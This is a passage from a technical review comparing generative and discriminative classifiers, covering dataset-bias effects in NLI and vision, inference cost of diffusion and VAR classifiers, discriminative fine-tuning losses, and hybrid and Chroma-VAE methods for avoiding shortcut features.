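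| Dataset and pretrained model | Discriminative | Generative, learned prior | Generative, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BART | 90.8% | 84.4% | 70.8% |
| SNLI, BERT | 90.5% | 81.4% | 65.9% |
| MNLI, BART | 85.7% | 73.9% | 64.2% |
| MNLI, BERT | 84.1% | 68.5% | 57.0% |

For BART on SNLI, the first drop of 6.4 points comes from modelling error, because exact models would make the same decisions either way. The second drop of 13.6 points comes from giving up the hypothesis-only bias.

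The other rows fit this interpretation. The first drop is larger for BERT, which has no pretrained decoder for generating text. It is also larger on MNLI, where premises come from many genres and are harder to predict than photo captions. The second drop is smaller on MNLI, where the hypothesis is less predictive of the label.

The two costs are linked, however, because the prior matters most when the likelihood only weakly favours one label. Suppose the hypothesis makes a wrong label eight times as probable as the right one. If the model's likelihood for the premise favours the right label by 20 to 1, the classifier is correct with either the learned prior or a uniform one, but if the ratio is only 3 to 1, the learned prior makes it choose the wrong label. When the hypothesis points to the right label, the learned prior can instead correct a weak likelihood. A better model of the premise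 would therefore also lose less accuracy when a uniform prior replaced the learned one. On the hard SNLI test set, where the learned prior usually misleads, this replacement raised BART's accuracy from 67.2% to 73.2%.

### Predicting the premise or the hypothesis

When Ding and colleagues' GenNLI predicted the premise instead of the hypothesis, its accuracy fell by 5.1 points on SNLI. On RTE, a small entailment dataset, it fell from 62.6% to 59.7%, a difference of about eight test examples.

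Besides the match with how workers wrote SNLI, Ding and colleagues suggest that removing information is easier than adding it. In an entailment pair, the premise usually says more than the hypothesis. A model can easily predict "animal" given "dog", but given "animal" it must spread its probability over possibilities such as dogs, horses and birds. If four animals are equally likely, predicting the correct one adds 2 bits to the loss, none of which helps to identify the label.

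The bits argument adds another reason. Write U(y|P) for the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, when only the premise P is known, and similarly for the hypothesis H. The label then saves

- U(y|P) − U(y|P, H) bits in predicting the hypothesis
- U(y|H) − U(y|P, H) bits in predicting the premise

Workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each SNLI premise, so the premise alone gives no information about the label, and U(y|P) is 1.58 bits. Asael and colleagues' bias-only model predicted the label from the hypothesis alone with 70.4% accuracy, so U(y|H) is at most 1.17 bits by Fano's inequality. The most the label can contribute is therefore at least 0.4 bits lower when the model predicts the premise than when it predicts the hypothesis, and this difference is the hypothesis-only bias measured in bits.

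The premise is also longer than the hypothesis, at about 14 words compared with 8. At 5 bits per word, knowing the label can reduce the bits needed to encode a hypothesis by up to 4%, but those needed for a premise by only 1.7%. Removing the hypothesis-only bias still requires predicting the premise. GenNLI is more accurate when it predicts the hypothesis, which is easier, and comparing both versions on the hard test set would show how much of that extra accuracy comes from the bias.

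### Better likelihood and better classification

If the label accounts for so little of the loss, a lower loss need not mean a better classifier. Fetaya and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used a flow model, which converts an image reversibly into numbers with a known distribution and so gives an exact likelihood, and PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. They trained each model to predict the image from the label, with and without an extra loss on the label. The last column gives the image loss per colour value, where lower means a better model of the images.

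| Model and data | Extra label loss | Accuracy | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, MNIST | No | 96.9% | 0.95 |
| Flow, MNIST | Yes | 99.0% | 1.10 |
| Flow, CIFAR-10 | No | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Flow, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | No | 25.5% | 3.05 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 85.8% | 3.34 |

The PixelCNN++ with the better likelihood classified only a quarter of the images correctly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so at 3.05 bits each it takes about 9,400 bits to encode, and knowing the label can reduce that by at most 3.3 bits. That is 0.001 bits per value, too little to show up in figures with two decimals. Adding a label loss raised accuracy by 60 points but increased the encoding length by about 890 bits per image.

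Fetaya and colleagues attribute the contrast between the datasets to how much uncertainty remains once the label is known. The average image of a 7 predicts most pixels of a new 7, whereas knowing that a photograph shows a cat reveals little about its position, pose or surroundings. They tested this explanation by putting MNIST digits on backgrounds from CIFAR-10. The digit's pixels still determined the label, but the negative log-likelihood rose from 1.10 to 4.58 bits per value. Accuracy stayed at 98%, though these models were trained with the extra label loss. The test therefore shows that inputs can be hard to model even when they are easy to classify, but it doesn't show how well a model trained on likelihood alone would have classified them.

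Li and colleagues found a much closer relationship between loss and accuracy. As their diffusion model trained on CelebA, its loss on validation images fell and its class-balanced accuracy rose. On Waterbirds, overfitting eventually made the loss rise again, and accuracy fell at the same time.

The two findings are compatible. Li and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of one model with a fixed objective, which may learn about images in general and about the label at the same pace. Fetaya and colleagues compared models with different objectives, which can learn more about one but less about the other. Validation loss is therefore a reasonable guide for deciding when to stop training a generative classifier, but a poor one for choosing between different kinds of generative classifier.

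The quality of generated images is an even poorer guide. Li and colleagues' CelebA model already had a class-balanced accuracy of 90% when its samples still contained obvious visual flaws. They explain why with a mixture of the classifier's distribution and some other distribution that does not depend on the label:

p̃(x|y) = λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) p_other(x)

The second term is the same for every label, so if the labels are equally common, the mixture classifies every image as the original does. At λ = 0.01, 99% of the mixture's samples come from the other distribution, which could be pure noise, but its loss per image is at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, higher than the original's.

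Good image generators can be bad classifiers. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) tested several on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 ImageNet classes. MeanFlow, which generates images in fewer steps than a standard diffusion model, classified 50.3% of images correctly, compared with 86.3% for a diffusion model with the same number of noise samples. Classifier-free guidance, a common technique for making generated images match their label more closely, lowered classification accuracy.

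Despite the bits argument, a generative classifier can be more accurate than a discriminative one. On Waterbirds, Camelyon17 and FMoW, Li and colleagues' diffusion models had higher in-distribution accuracy than every discriminative baseline, although the label is a far smaller share of an image's information than of a sentence's. Even if the label contributes little to the loss, a model can still learn to use it if training continues long enough and the model has the capacity to learn the rest of the input as well. The discriminative networks, trained from scratch, may also have overfitted more.

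The diffusion objective probably helps too, because it gives less weight than the exact likelihood to the lowest noise levels, where the model has to predict fine detail that rarely matters for the label. The image encoder discards some of this detail before training starts. PixelCNN++, by contrast, is trained to predict every colour value.

Larger generative models did better on FMoW and CivilComments, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. But on Camelyon17, a smaller diffusion model was considerably more accurate at the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to overfitting.

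### The cost of classifying one input

A generative text classifier scores the text once per label, so on a two-label dataset such as CivilComments it does only twice as much computation as a discriminative one. Kasa and colleagues note in their 2025 comparison that processing the labels in parallel reduces the delay but not the computation. They recommend discriminative encoders where speed matters.

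The difficulty grows when there are many possible answers. Lewis and Fan's model had an exact-match score of 76.8% with 250 candidate answers, 76.2% with 100, and 55.7% with 10.

Diffusion classifiers need much more compute because they use many noise samples for every label. On FMoW, Li and colleagues used 100 samples for each of the 62 classes and another 400 for each of the five leading classes, so classifying one image took 8,200 passes through the model. They call the compute that generative classifiers need at inference "impractically high", especially for diffusion models.

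Most attempts to reduce this computation discard unlikely labels early. *BiGain* (2026) uses a staged procedure that gives every remaining class the same number of trials, drops those with the highest average error and repeats. *Just Leaf It* (2024) first compares broad categories and then only the subcategories of the best ones, for a speedup of up to 60% without a general loss of accuracy. *Noise Matters* (2025) instead learns a suitable noise pattern from a few labelled images per class. On ImageNet, this was 3.19 points more accurate than averaging over five random patterns and took about 24% as long, including the time to learn the pattern.

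Early pruning fails when the differences between labels are too fine for a rough estimate to detect. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a classifier that counts the objects in an image by choosing from 50 possible counts. A shortlist of five contained the correct count only 14.3% of the time, compared with 10% for a random shortlist. A shortlist of twenty contained it 54.1% of the time, compared with 40% for a random one.

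Chen and colleagues reduced computation much more by replacing the diffusion model with a visual autoregressive (VAR) model. This model represents an image as a series of grids of tokens, from coarse to fine, and predicts each grid from the coarser ones. Like a language model, it computes the likelihood under one label in a single pass. The coarsest five grids contain only 55 of the 680 tokens, so the classifier can rule out most labels with little computation before it processes the finer grids. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 and billions of arithmetic operations per image.

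| Classifier | Accuracy | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (discriminative) | 91.9% | 4.1 |
| ViT-B/16 (discriminative) | 94.2% | 16.9 |
| IBINN (flow) | 51.1% | 9.2 |
| Diffusion, two stages | 90.3% | 415,056 |
| VAR, basic version | 83.3% | 14,105 |
| VAR, improved version | 89.3% | 4,649 |

The improved version needs 89 times less computation than the diffusion classifier and is one point less accurate. It still needs about 1,100 times as much as ResNet-50, which is more accurate than either. IBINN, also a generative classifier, needs little computation because it converts the image only once and compares the result with a cluster for each class, but it got barely half the images right.

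Part of the VAR model's improvement came from reducing errors in the likelihood. An imperceptible change to the image altered 69% of its tokens, which also changed the likelihood. Averaging the likelihood over ten slightly altered versions raised accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3% without further training. The model already contained much of the information needed to identify the class, but random variation in the likelihood partly hid it.

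The improved VAR model needs less computation than the diffusion classifier but was less robust on ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces photographs with drawings. The two-stage diffusion classifier got 53.7% right, ResNet-50 45.5% and the improved VAR model 34.0%. Chen and colleagues tested only ten images per class, but these differences are too large to be sampling error. They conclude that the diffusion model's advantage on drawings probably comes from learning to remove noise, not from predicting the input. ImageNet-Sketch tests a change of style rather than a reversed correlation, so we can't infer from this result whether a VAR model would also do worse than a diffusion model on Waterbirds. The VAR model's early pruning could be a particular risk on Waterbirds if that test were extended to many species, since the coarsest grids may capture the background better than the bird.

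## Discriminative fine-tuning and other combinations of the two objectives

Ordinary generative training never compares one label with another. The model sees each input only with its correct label, and its loss does not depend on how probable the input would have been under a wrong one. Lewis and Fan point out that a question-answering model trained this way can become a good language model of questions while ignoring the answers they belong to. Discriminative fine-tuning adds the missing comparison. It starts from a trained generative classifier, converts its likelihoods into label probabilities by Bayes' rule, and trains on the label:

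L = −log [ p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) p(y′) ]

where y is the correct label and the sum runs over all labels y′. This is the usual cross-entropy loss of a discriminative classifier, but the probability still comes from scoring the input once under each label. The model can lower the loss by making the input more probable under the correct label or less probable under the others.

For natural language inference the sum has three terms. In question answering it could have thousands, so Lewis and Fan included only the 100 answers with the highest prior and skipped any question whose correct answer was not among them. They also kept the answer prior fixed during fine-tuning, which saved memory and made training more stable.

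### The choice of loss

Ding and colleagues compared this log loss with five alternatives. With a uniform prior, all six depend only on the input's log-likelihood under each label. Here, s denotes the log-likelihood under the correct label and s′ the log-likelihood under any label.

- The log loss is −s + log Σ exp(s′), summed over all labels.
- The perceptron loss is −s + max s′. It is zero whenever the correct label has the highest score.
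- The hinge loss adds 1 to the score of each wrong label before taking the maximum, so the correct label has to lead by at least 1.
- The softmax-margin loss adds the same 1 inside the sum of the log loss.
- The Bayes risk is the probability that the model gives to the wrong labels.
- The infinilog loss, which Ding and colleagues introduced, is the log loss with the correct label left out of the sum.

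Suppose a hypothesis has a log-likelihood of −70 under the correct label and −71 and −74 under the other two. The table gives the losses for this example before and after training raises the log-likelihood under the correct label to −65.

| Loss | Correct label at −70 | Correct label at −65 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | 0 | 0 |
| Bayes risk | 0.28 | 0.003 |
| Log | 0.33 | 0.003 |
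| Softmax-margin | 0.72 | 0.007 |
| Infinilog | −0.95 | −5.95 |

At −65, the log loss and its gradient are both close to zero. The gradient with respect to the correct label's score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is that label's probability, and it falls from 0.28 to 0.003. Log-loss fine-tuning therefore brings back the saturation that generative training avoids. If the lead of six comes from a shortcut, such as the word "not" in a contradiction, the example has little further effect on the model.

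The infinilog loss equals −log(p/(1 − p)), the negative log-odds of the correct label. It has no lower limit, and its pull on the correct label's score always has strength 1, so it does not saturate. Training with it still favors using a shortcut, however. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, a core feature always matches the label and a shortcut matches it 950 times. If the difference in log-likelihood is a weighted sum of the two features, the infinilog loss pulls on the core weight with a constant strength of 1,000 and on the shortcut weight with a constant strength of 950 − 50 = 900. The shortcut's weight therefore stays at nine tenths of the core feature's weight however long training lasts. Under the log loss, by contrast, the 50 exceptions eventually pull harder than the other examples and stop the shortcut's weight from growing. With two such shortcuts, a classifier trained with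 the infinilog loss would get an example wrong whenever both shortcuts failed.

### Gains in ordinary accuracy

Fine-tuning raised the exact-match score of Lewis and Fan's model on the SQuAD development set from 72.3% to 76.8%. The same model trained only with the discriminative loss reached 64.5%. Lewis and Fan conclude that generative training teaches the model relationships between question, answer and passage, which fine-tuning then calibrates.

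Ding and colleagues found smaller effects with GenNLI. The table gives its accuracy after fine-tuning with each loss.

| Fine-tuning loss | SNLI, 100 examples per label | SNLI, full | MNLI, full | RTE, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.1% | – | 61.7% |
| Bayes risk | 49.0% | 80.1% | 66.2% | 61.4% |
| Perceptron | 49.6% | 80.4% | 66.3% | 61.1% |
| Log | 49.1% | 80.7% | 66.2% | 60.5% |
| Hinge | 49.9% | 81.1% | 67.1% | 62.2% |
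| Softmax-margin | 50.6% | 81.9% | 67.5% | 62.2% |
| Infinilog | 50.0% | 82.2% | 67.3% | 62.6% |

The hinge, softmax-margin and infinilog losses beat the log loss in every column. With all three, the model continues to train on an example after the correct label scores slightly higher than the others. The differences among the three are mostly too small to matter, because the standard error on the SNLI test set is about 0.4 points. On RTE, fine-tuning with the log loss lowered accuracy, but only by about three examples.

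Without generative training, GenNLI still reached 80.1% on SNLI and 60.3% on RTE. Leaving out fine-tuning lowered SNLI accuracy slightly more than leaving out generative training did.

Ding and colleagues say that they used infinilog unless otherwise specified, but GenNLI's main results on small training sets almost always match those of whichever loss did best in this comparison at that training set size. On SNLI, choosing the best loss adds less than a point to the infinilog results, so with infinilog alone GenNLI would still have led RoBERTa at 100 examples per label.

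Fine-tuning also makes the model worse at generating text. For a premise beginning "There is no child holding a water gun", GenNLI generated the contradiction "A child is holding a water gun" before fine-tuning and "There is child child holding a water gun with water" after it. The discriminative loss doesn't penalize this because it depends only on a sentence's relative probability under the different labels, so it stays the same if the sentence becomes a thousand times less probable under all of them.

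### Fine-tuning diffusion classifiers

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition*, applied the same idea to images. They adapted Stable Diffusion to photographs of faces, with a description such as "a photo of a happy facial expression" in place of a label token. Let d₊ be the denoising error under the correct description and d₋ the error under a randomly chosen wrong one. Their simplest fine-tuning loss is

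d₊ − d₋

The denoising error stands in for the negative log-likelihood, so this has the same form as the infinilog loss with two labels. It also has no lower limit, and Dong and colleagues warn that it can make training unstable. Both errors can rise sharply while the difference between them keeps improving, and the model then no longer models faces well. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned for only 15 passes over the data and chose their training settings by validation accuracy, which may have prevented this problem.

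The remedy is a margin. Training stops pushing on an example once the wrong description's error exceeds the correct one's by a set amount. In the best version, the amount is 1% of the error for that image and noise level, so harder images get a larger margin:

max(d₊ − d₋ + 0.01 d₊, 0)

The table gives accuracy on three facial expression datasets, each with seven classes. The second row uses the simple difference with a weight on the wrong description's error.

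| Training | RAF-DB | SFEW-2.0 | AffectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising only | 83.7% | 48.4% | 59.6% |
| Weighted difference | 85.2% | 49.8% | 60.3% |
| Fixed margin | 87.2% | 53.0% | 61.6% |
| Adaptive margin | 90.1% | 56.2% | 63.9% |
| Best discriminative classifier | 92.2% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

Fine-tuning closed about three quarters of the gap to the best discriminative classifier on RAF-DB and about half of it on the other two datasets. Unlike the diffusion model, the best discriminative classifiers were first trained on other face images.

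Fine-tuning with the adaptive margin reduces computation more than it improves accuracy. On RAF-DB, the model trained only on denoising needed 100 noise levels to reach 83.7% accuracy, and reached only 55.7% with its best single level. With the adaptive margin, a single level gave 89.2%. A diffusion classifier fine-tuned this way needs only one pass per label, much like a generative text classifier.

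According to Dong and colleagues, the fine-tuned model was also more robust than discriminative classifiers to noise, blur and adversarial changes to the image. None of these reverses a correlation in the training data. Like the hinge loss, the margin loss is zero once an example reaches the required margin. If a shortcut were enough to reach it, this loss would leave the model nothing more to learn from that example.

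*MCLR* (2026), a paper on conditional generation, derives what contrasting the classes does to the distribution a model learns. For one contrastive objective, the optimum is

p*(x|c) ∝ p_ref(x|c) [p(x|c)/p(x)]^(1/β)

where c is the class, p_ref is the model before this training and β is a setting. The model no longer learns the true p(x|c), but exaggerates whatever distinguishes the class from the others. If p_ref is exact, the log-likelihood ratio between two classes grows by a factor of 1 + 1/β, apart from a constant. With β = 1, the evidence from a shortcut doubles and so does the evidence from the core feature, so their relative influence stays the same. The paper also warns that the ratio in brackets can become ill-conditioned and push the model towards unstable solutions.

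### Keeping a known bias out of fine-tuning

Asael and colleagues wanted to recover the accuracy of their generative classifier without restoring the hypothesis-only bias. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a hypothesis-only model, p(y|H), and freeze it.
2. Train the generative model of the premise, p(P|y,H).
3. Fine-tune the generative model with the log loss, using the frozen hypothesis-only model as the prior.
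4. At test time, replace that prior with a uniform one.

It may seem odd to fine-tune with a biased prior. The reason is that the log loss is lowest when the classifier's output matches the true p(y|P,H) of the training data, which includes the bias. If π(y|H) is the prior during fine-tuning, the likelihoods that achieve this are

p̃(P|y,H) ∝ p(P|y,H) p(y|H) / π(y|H)

where the proportionality is across labels. With a uniform π, the likelihoods have to absorb the bias p(y|H). With an exact hypothesis-only prior the two factors cancel, and the likelihoods can stay unbiased.

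The earlier example with two possible premises illustrates the difference. In it, 90% of the examples with a certain hypothesis were contradictions, and premise r₁ had a true likelihood of 0.8 under entailment and 0.2 under contradiction. The table shows likelihoods that minimise the fine-tuning loss.

| Prior in fine-tuning | r₁ if entailment | r₁ if contradiction | Entailment at test, uniform prior |
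|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.08 | 0.18 | 31% |
| Hypothesis-only (0.1 and 0.9) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the first row, the model gives the two real premises a total probability of only 0.1 under entailment and the other 0.9 to sentences that nobody would write. The generative loss penalises this because real entailments become improbable, but the discriminative loss does not. Asael and colleagues' proof that a uniform prior makes the classifier unbiased holds for any likelihoods, so it still applies to this model. On real data, however, the classifier is as biased as an ordinary discriminative one.

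The next table gives the results with BART. Each cell shows accuracy on the ordinary test set, accuracy on the hard set and the generalisation gap.

| Bias | Discriminative | Generative | Generative, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, hypothesis | 90.8 / 81.0 / 9.7 | 70.8 / 73.2 / −2.4 | 86.3 / 82.2 / 4.1 |
| MNLI, hypothesis | 85.7 / 78.8 / 6.8 | 64.2 / 64.1 / 0.1 | 79.7 / 76.5 / 3.2 |
| MNLI, overlap | 86.4 / 79.7 / 6.7 | 63.7 / 65.6 / −1.9 | 79.9 / 75.0 / 4.9 |

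Fine-tuning recovered between 70% and 80% of the accuracy lost on the ordinary test sets. On the hard sets, it recovered all of the loss for SNLI, about five sixths for MNLI with the hypothesis bias, and two thirds for MNLI with the overlap bias. But it also brought back part of the gap.

Asael and colleagues write that the fine-tuned models match or surpass the discriminative baselines on the hard sets for hypothesis-only bias. This is true on SNLI, where the fine-tuned model leads by 1.2 points, but on MNLI it trails by 2.4 points. Its smaller gap between easy and hard examples on SNLI comes mostly from lower accuracy on the easy ones, about 88% compared with 96% for the discriminative model.

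On each dataset, the best earlier discriminative method listed in the same paper is more accurate than the fine-tuned model on both the ordinary and the hard test set. For SNLI, this is a method by Rabeeh Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues that uses a bias-only model during training, but its accuracy gap between the two test sets is larger than the fine-tuned model's.

The procedure is also slow. Fine-tuning took 15 to 20 hours, on top of 7 to 8 hours for generative training, while a discriminative model took 6 to 7 hours in total.

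### Whether the generative model contributes anything

Asael and colleagues repeated the experiment on the SNLI validation set using different priors, with and without the generative stage. Each cell gives accuracy on the hard examples and the gap.

| Prior in fine-tuning | Prior at test | With generative training | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Uniform | 77.2 / 13.2 | 76.5 / 13.5 |
| Uniform | Hypothesis-only | 70.3 / 19.0 | 71.7 / 18.0 |
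| Hypothesis-only | Hypothesis-only | 75.5 / 14.5 | 76.1 / 13.9 |
| Hypothesis-only | Uniform | 80.6 / 6.6 | 80.5 / 6.6 |

The discriminative baseline got 79.6% of the hard examples right and had a gap of 11.9 points.

The formula for the fine-tuned likelihoods predicts this pattern. Using the same prior in fine-tuning and at test time, whether uniform or hypothesis-only, gives roughly the biased p(y|P,H), and both versions have gaps slightly larger than the discriminative baseline's. Fine-tuning with a uniform prior and then adding the hypothesis-only prior at test time counts the bias twice and produces the largest gaps. The gap shrinks only when a prior used in fine-tuning is removed at test time.

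Scoring the premise under each label therefore gave no protection by itself. With a uniform prior throughout, the fine-tuned generative classifier was more biased than the discriminative one and less accurate on the hard examples. The generative stage made almost no difference to the averages in any row. In the last row it lowered the standard deviation of hard-set accuracy between runs from 1.2 points to 0.1, but in the other three the standard deviation was slightly higher with it. Asael and colleagues add that the version without the generative stage was slightly unstable and did worse on the test sets, but they give no figures.

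The benefit seems to come mainly from factoring out the bias-only model. Fine-tuning with a frozen hypothesis-only prior and then dropping that prior is product-of-experts training, the discriminative method described earlier, with log-likelihoods of the premise as the main model's scores. Saturation is useful in this method because it makes the main model learn mostly from examples that the bias does not explain. When the likelihoods do not yet favour any label, the gradient on the correct label's score has magnitude 0.1 if the prior gives that label a probability of 90%, and 0.95 if the prior gives it only 5%.

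A direct test would be to fine-tune a discriminative BART with the same frozen prior. If that model matched the 80.6%, the generative scoring would be unnecessary. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' result suggests it would come close, although they used a different model and training method.

Lewis and Fan's model, by contrast, lost 12.3 points of exact match without the generative stage. One likely reason is pretraining. BART had already learned to generate text, whereas most of Lewis and Fan's question decoder started untrained. But pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because GenNLI's decoder had no pretraining apart from its word vectors, and GenNLI lost only 2.1 points on SNLI without the generative stage. The discriminative loss may have been enough to train GenNLI because SNLI has about six times as many training examples as SQuAD, and three labels instead of 100 candidate answers.

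Lewis and Fan froze their prior during fine-tuning, as Asael and colleagues did, but kept it at test time. On their deliberately biased training sets, where each passage contained only one date or one person, the prior could identify nearly every training answer without the question. The log loss would have been close to zero even without the question's likelihood, so fine-tuning would have changed little. The model's large lead on those sets was therefore probably due to the generative stage, though Lewis and Fan did not report results there without fine-tuning. A generative stage may matter most when, as here, the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut that discriminative training could use.

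### Training on both objectives at once

One can also combine the two objectives instead of applying them one after the other. In 2003 Rajat Raina and colleagues divided the parameters between the objectives. They trained naive Bayes on each part of a document, such as a message's subject line and body, and then learned discriminatively how much weight to give each part. These weights can correct the double counting described earlier. If three identity words that always occur together formed their own part, a weight of one third would reduce their combined factor from 27 to 3. In 2006 Andrew McCallum and colleagues trained a single model on a weighted product of several conditional likelihoods, including those of the label given the input and the input given the label.

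Julia Lasserre and colleagues proposed a continuous transition between the two approaches, also in 2006. As *Exponential Family Hybrid Semi-Supervised Learning* (2010) explains, their model has one set of parameters for p(y|x), another for p(x), and a prior that keeps the two sets close. If the prior forces the sets to be equal, the model is fully generative, and if it leaves them independent, the model is fully discriminative. *Hybrid VAE* (2017) points out that this approach does not work for neural networks, because the distance between two networks' weights is a poor measure of how differently the networks behave.

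Neural hybrids usually add the losses instead:

L = −log p(x) − λ log p(y|x)

The weight λ must be large for the label to matter. With the earlier illustrative figures of 70 bits for an SNLI premise and 1.58 bits for its label, λ would have to be about 44 to make the two terms equal. An autoregressive pseudo-generative classifier has λ = 1, because the label is one more token at the end of the text. In their 2025 comparison, Kasa and colleagues describe such training as learning two tasks at once, with the tasks competing for capacity in a small model.

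*Differentiable TAN Structure Learning for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2020) reports that hybrid classifiers often have higher ordinary accuracy than purely discriminative ones, because the generative term acts as a regulariser. A hybrid that predicts with p(y|x) has the same ideal solution as a discriminative classifier, including the weight it gives to a shortcut. The generative term can therefore reduce reliance on the shortcut only by changing which features the model learns from limited data. Li and colleagues saw no such benefit on CivilComments. Kasa and colleagues (2026) saw one for some pseudo-generative models, and suggest that robustness depends mostly on how a model gets from generative training to a prediction.

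A joint energy-based model is a hybrid that needs no extra network. An ordinary classifier computes a score f_y(x) for each label and turns the scores into probabilities by comparing them. Adding the same number to every score leaves those probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the scores is free to represent something else. The joint model uses it for the probability of the input:

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

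p(x) = Σ exp(f_y(x)) / Z

where the sum runs over the labels and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z cancels in p(y|x) but not in p(x), and nobody can compute it exactly for images. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to generate samples from the model during training, at a cost of about 20 extra steps per update. According to the same paper, earlier work found that such training improves robustness to adversarial changes, the accuracy of the model's confidence, and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs. Detecting an unfamiliar input is a different task from classifying it correctly, so these results do not show that the models avoid shortcuts.

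*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses a joint energy-based model to vary the balance between the two objectives while holding architecture, size and data fixed. The study examines how well models align with people, and it favours an intermediate balance. Applying the same design to data with a known shortcut would avoid the differences in architecture that complicate comparisons of GPT-2 with BERT.

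### Isolating the shortcut in part of the representation

Yang and colleagues propose Chroma-VAE, which uses generative training to separate the shortcut from everything else. It starts with a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. Chroma-VAE divides the list into two parts, z₁ and z₂. The decoder uses both, but a classifier trained at the same time uses only z₁.

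The classification loss pushes the features that predict the label with the least information into z₁. If a shortcut takes little information to encode, it ends up there, and z₂ encodes the rest of the image for the decoder. Yang and colleagues then discard the first classifier, freeze the encoder and train a new classifier on z₂ alone. The final classifier is discriminative, and the generative objective keeps information that the first classifier did not need.

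One test of the method used images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so the digit's shape could predict the label only 75% of the time. The colour matched the label in 90% of the training images and 10% of the shifted test images.

| Classifier | Same correlation | Reversed correlation |
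|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 87.8% | 17.8% |
| VAE and classifier, trained together | 89.0% | 13.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Discriminative, black-and-white images | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| Chroma-VAE | 72.5% | 72.4% |

Chroma-VAE came close to the 75% limit in both cases, while the undivided VAE relied on colour as much as the discriminative classifier did. Part of Chroma-VAE's lead may come from its final classifier, which averages out the wrong labels by predicting the majority label among an image's nearest neighbours. A network trained on black-and-white images, which also could not use colour, was 7 to 12 points less accurate than Chroma-VAE.

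The table below gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy on harder tasks. In the first two tasks, the shortcut matched the label in every training image. In the second, each image combines a handwritten digit (the shortcut) with a coat or a dress. In the third, 90% of the X-rays from one source showed no pneumonia, and 90% of those from the other source showed pneumonia.

| Task | Discriminative | Just Train Twice | Chroma-VAE |
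|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour | 64.2 / 29.4 | 65.3 / 28.3 | 82.0 / 54.4 |
| Digit and clothing | 50.4 / 0.6 | 50.6 / 0.8 | 78.5 / 73.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 85.0 / 10.3 | 64.2 / 52.3 | 59.9 / 57.8 |

The first two results are strong because the training data contain none of the exceptions that Just Train Twice depends on. The X-ray result is much weaker. Chroma-VAE has the best worst-group accuracy, but it is only 8 points above chance, and average accuracy fell by 25 points. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the VAE, which does not model X-rays well enough to preserve the signs of disease.

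The Chroma-VAE experiments also tested a generative classifier, with a VAE for each class, on the CelebA photographs with a blue patch. When the patch was moved from the blond people to everyone else, the generative classifier got 4.0% of the photographs right, compared with 4.5% for the discriminative one and 87.2% for Chroma-VAE. This is direct evidence that modelling p(x|y) does not prevent reliance on a shortcut, but the test is severe because no training photograph of a person with other hair had the patch, so even an exact model would treat the patch as proof of blond hair. The results without any patches are more informative, and the generative classifier was also much worse there, at 61.2% against 90.9%. It had the lowest accuracy of all the classifiers on data with the training correlation, so a poor model of the images probably contributed.

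Unlike Asael and colleagues' method, Chroma-VAE does not require anyone to specify which part of the input contains the bias. It relies instead on the shortcut being simpler than the core feature. Yang and colleagues note that a whole background, as in Waterbirds, may contain too much information to fit into z₁. It would be worse if the core feature were the simplest way to predict the label, because it would then go into z₁ and the final classifier would have to predict the label without it.
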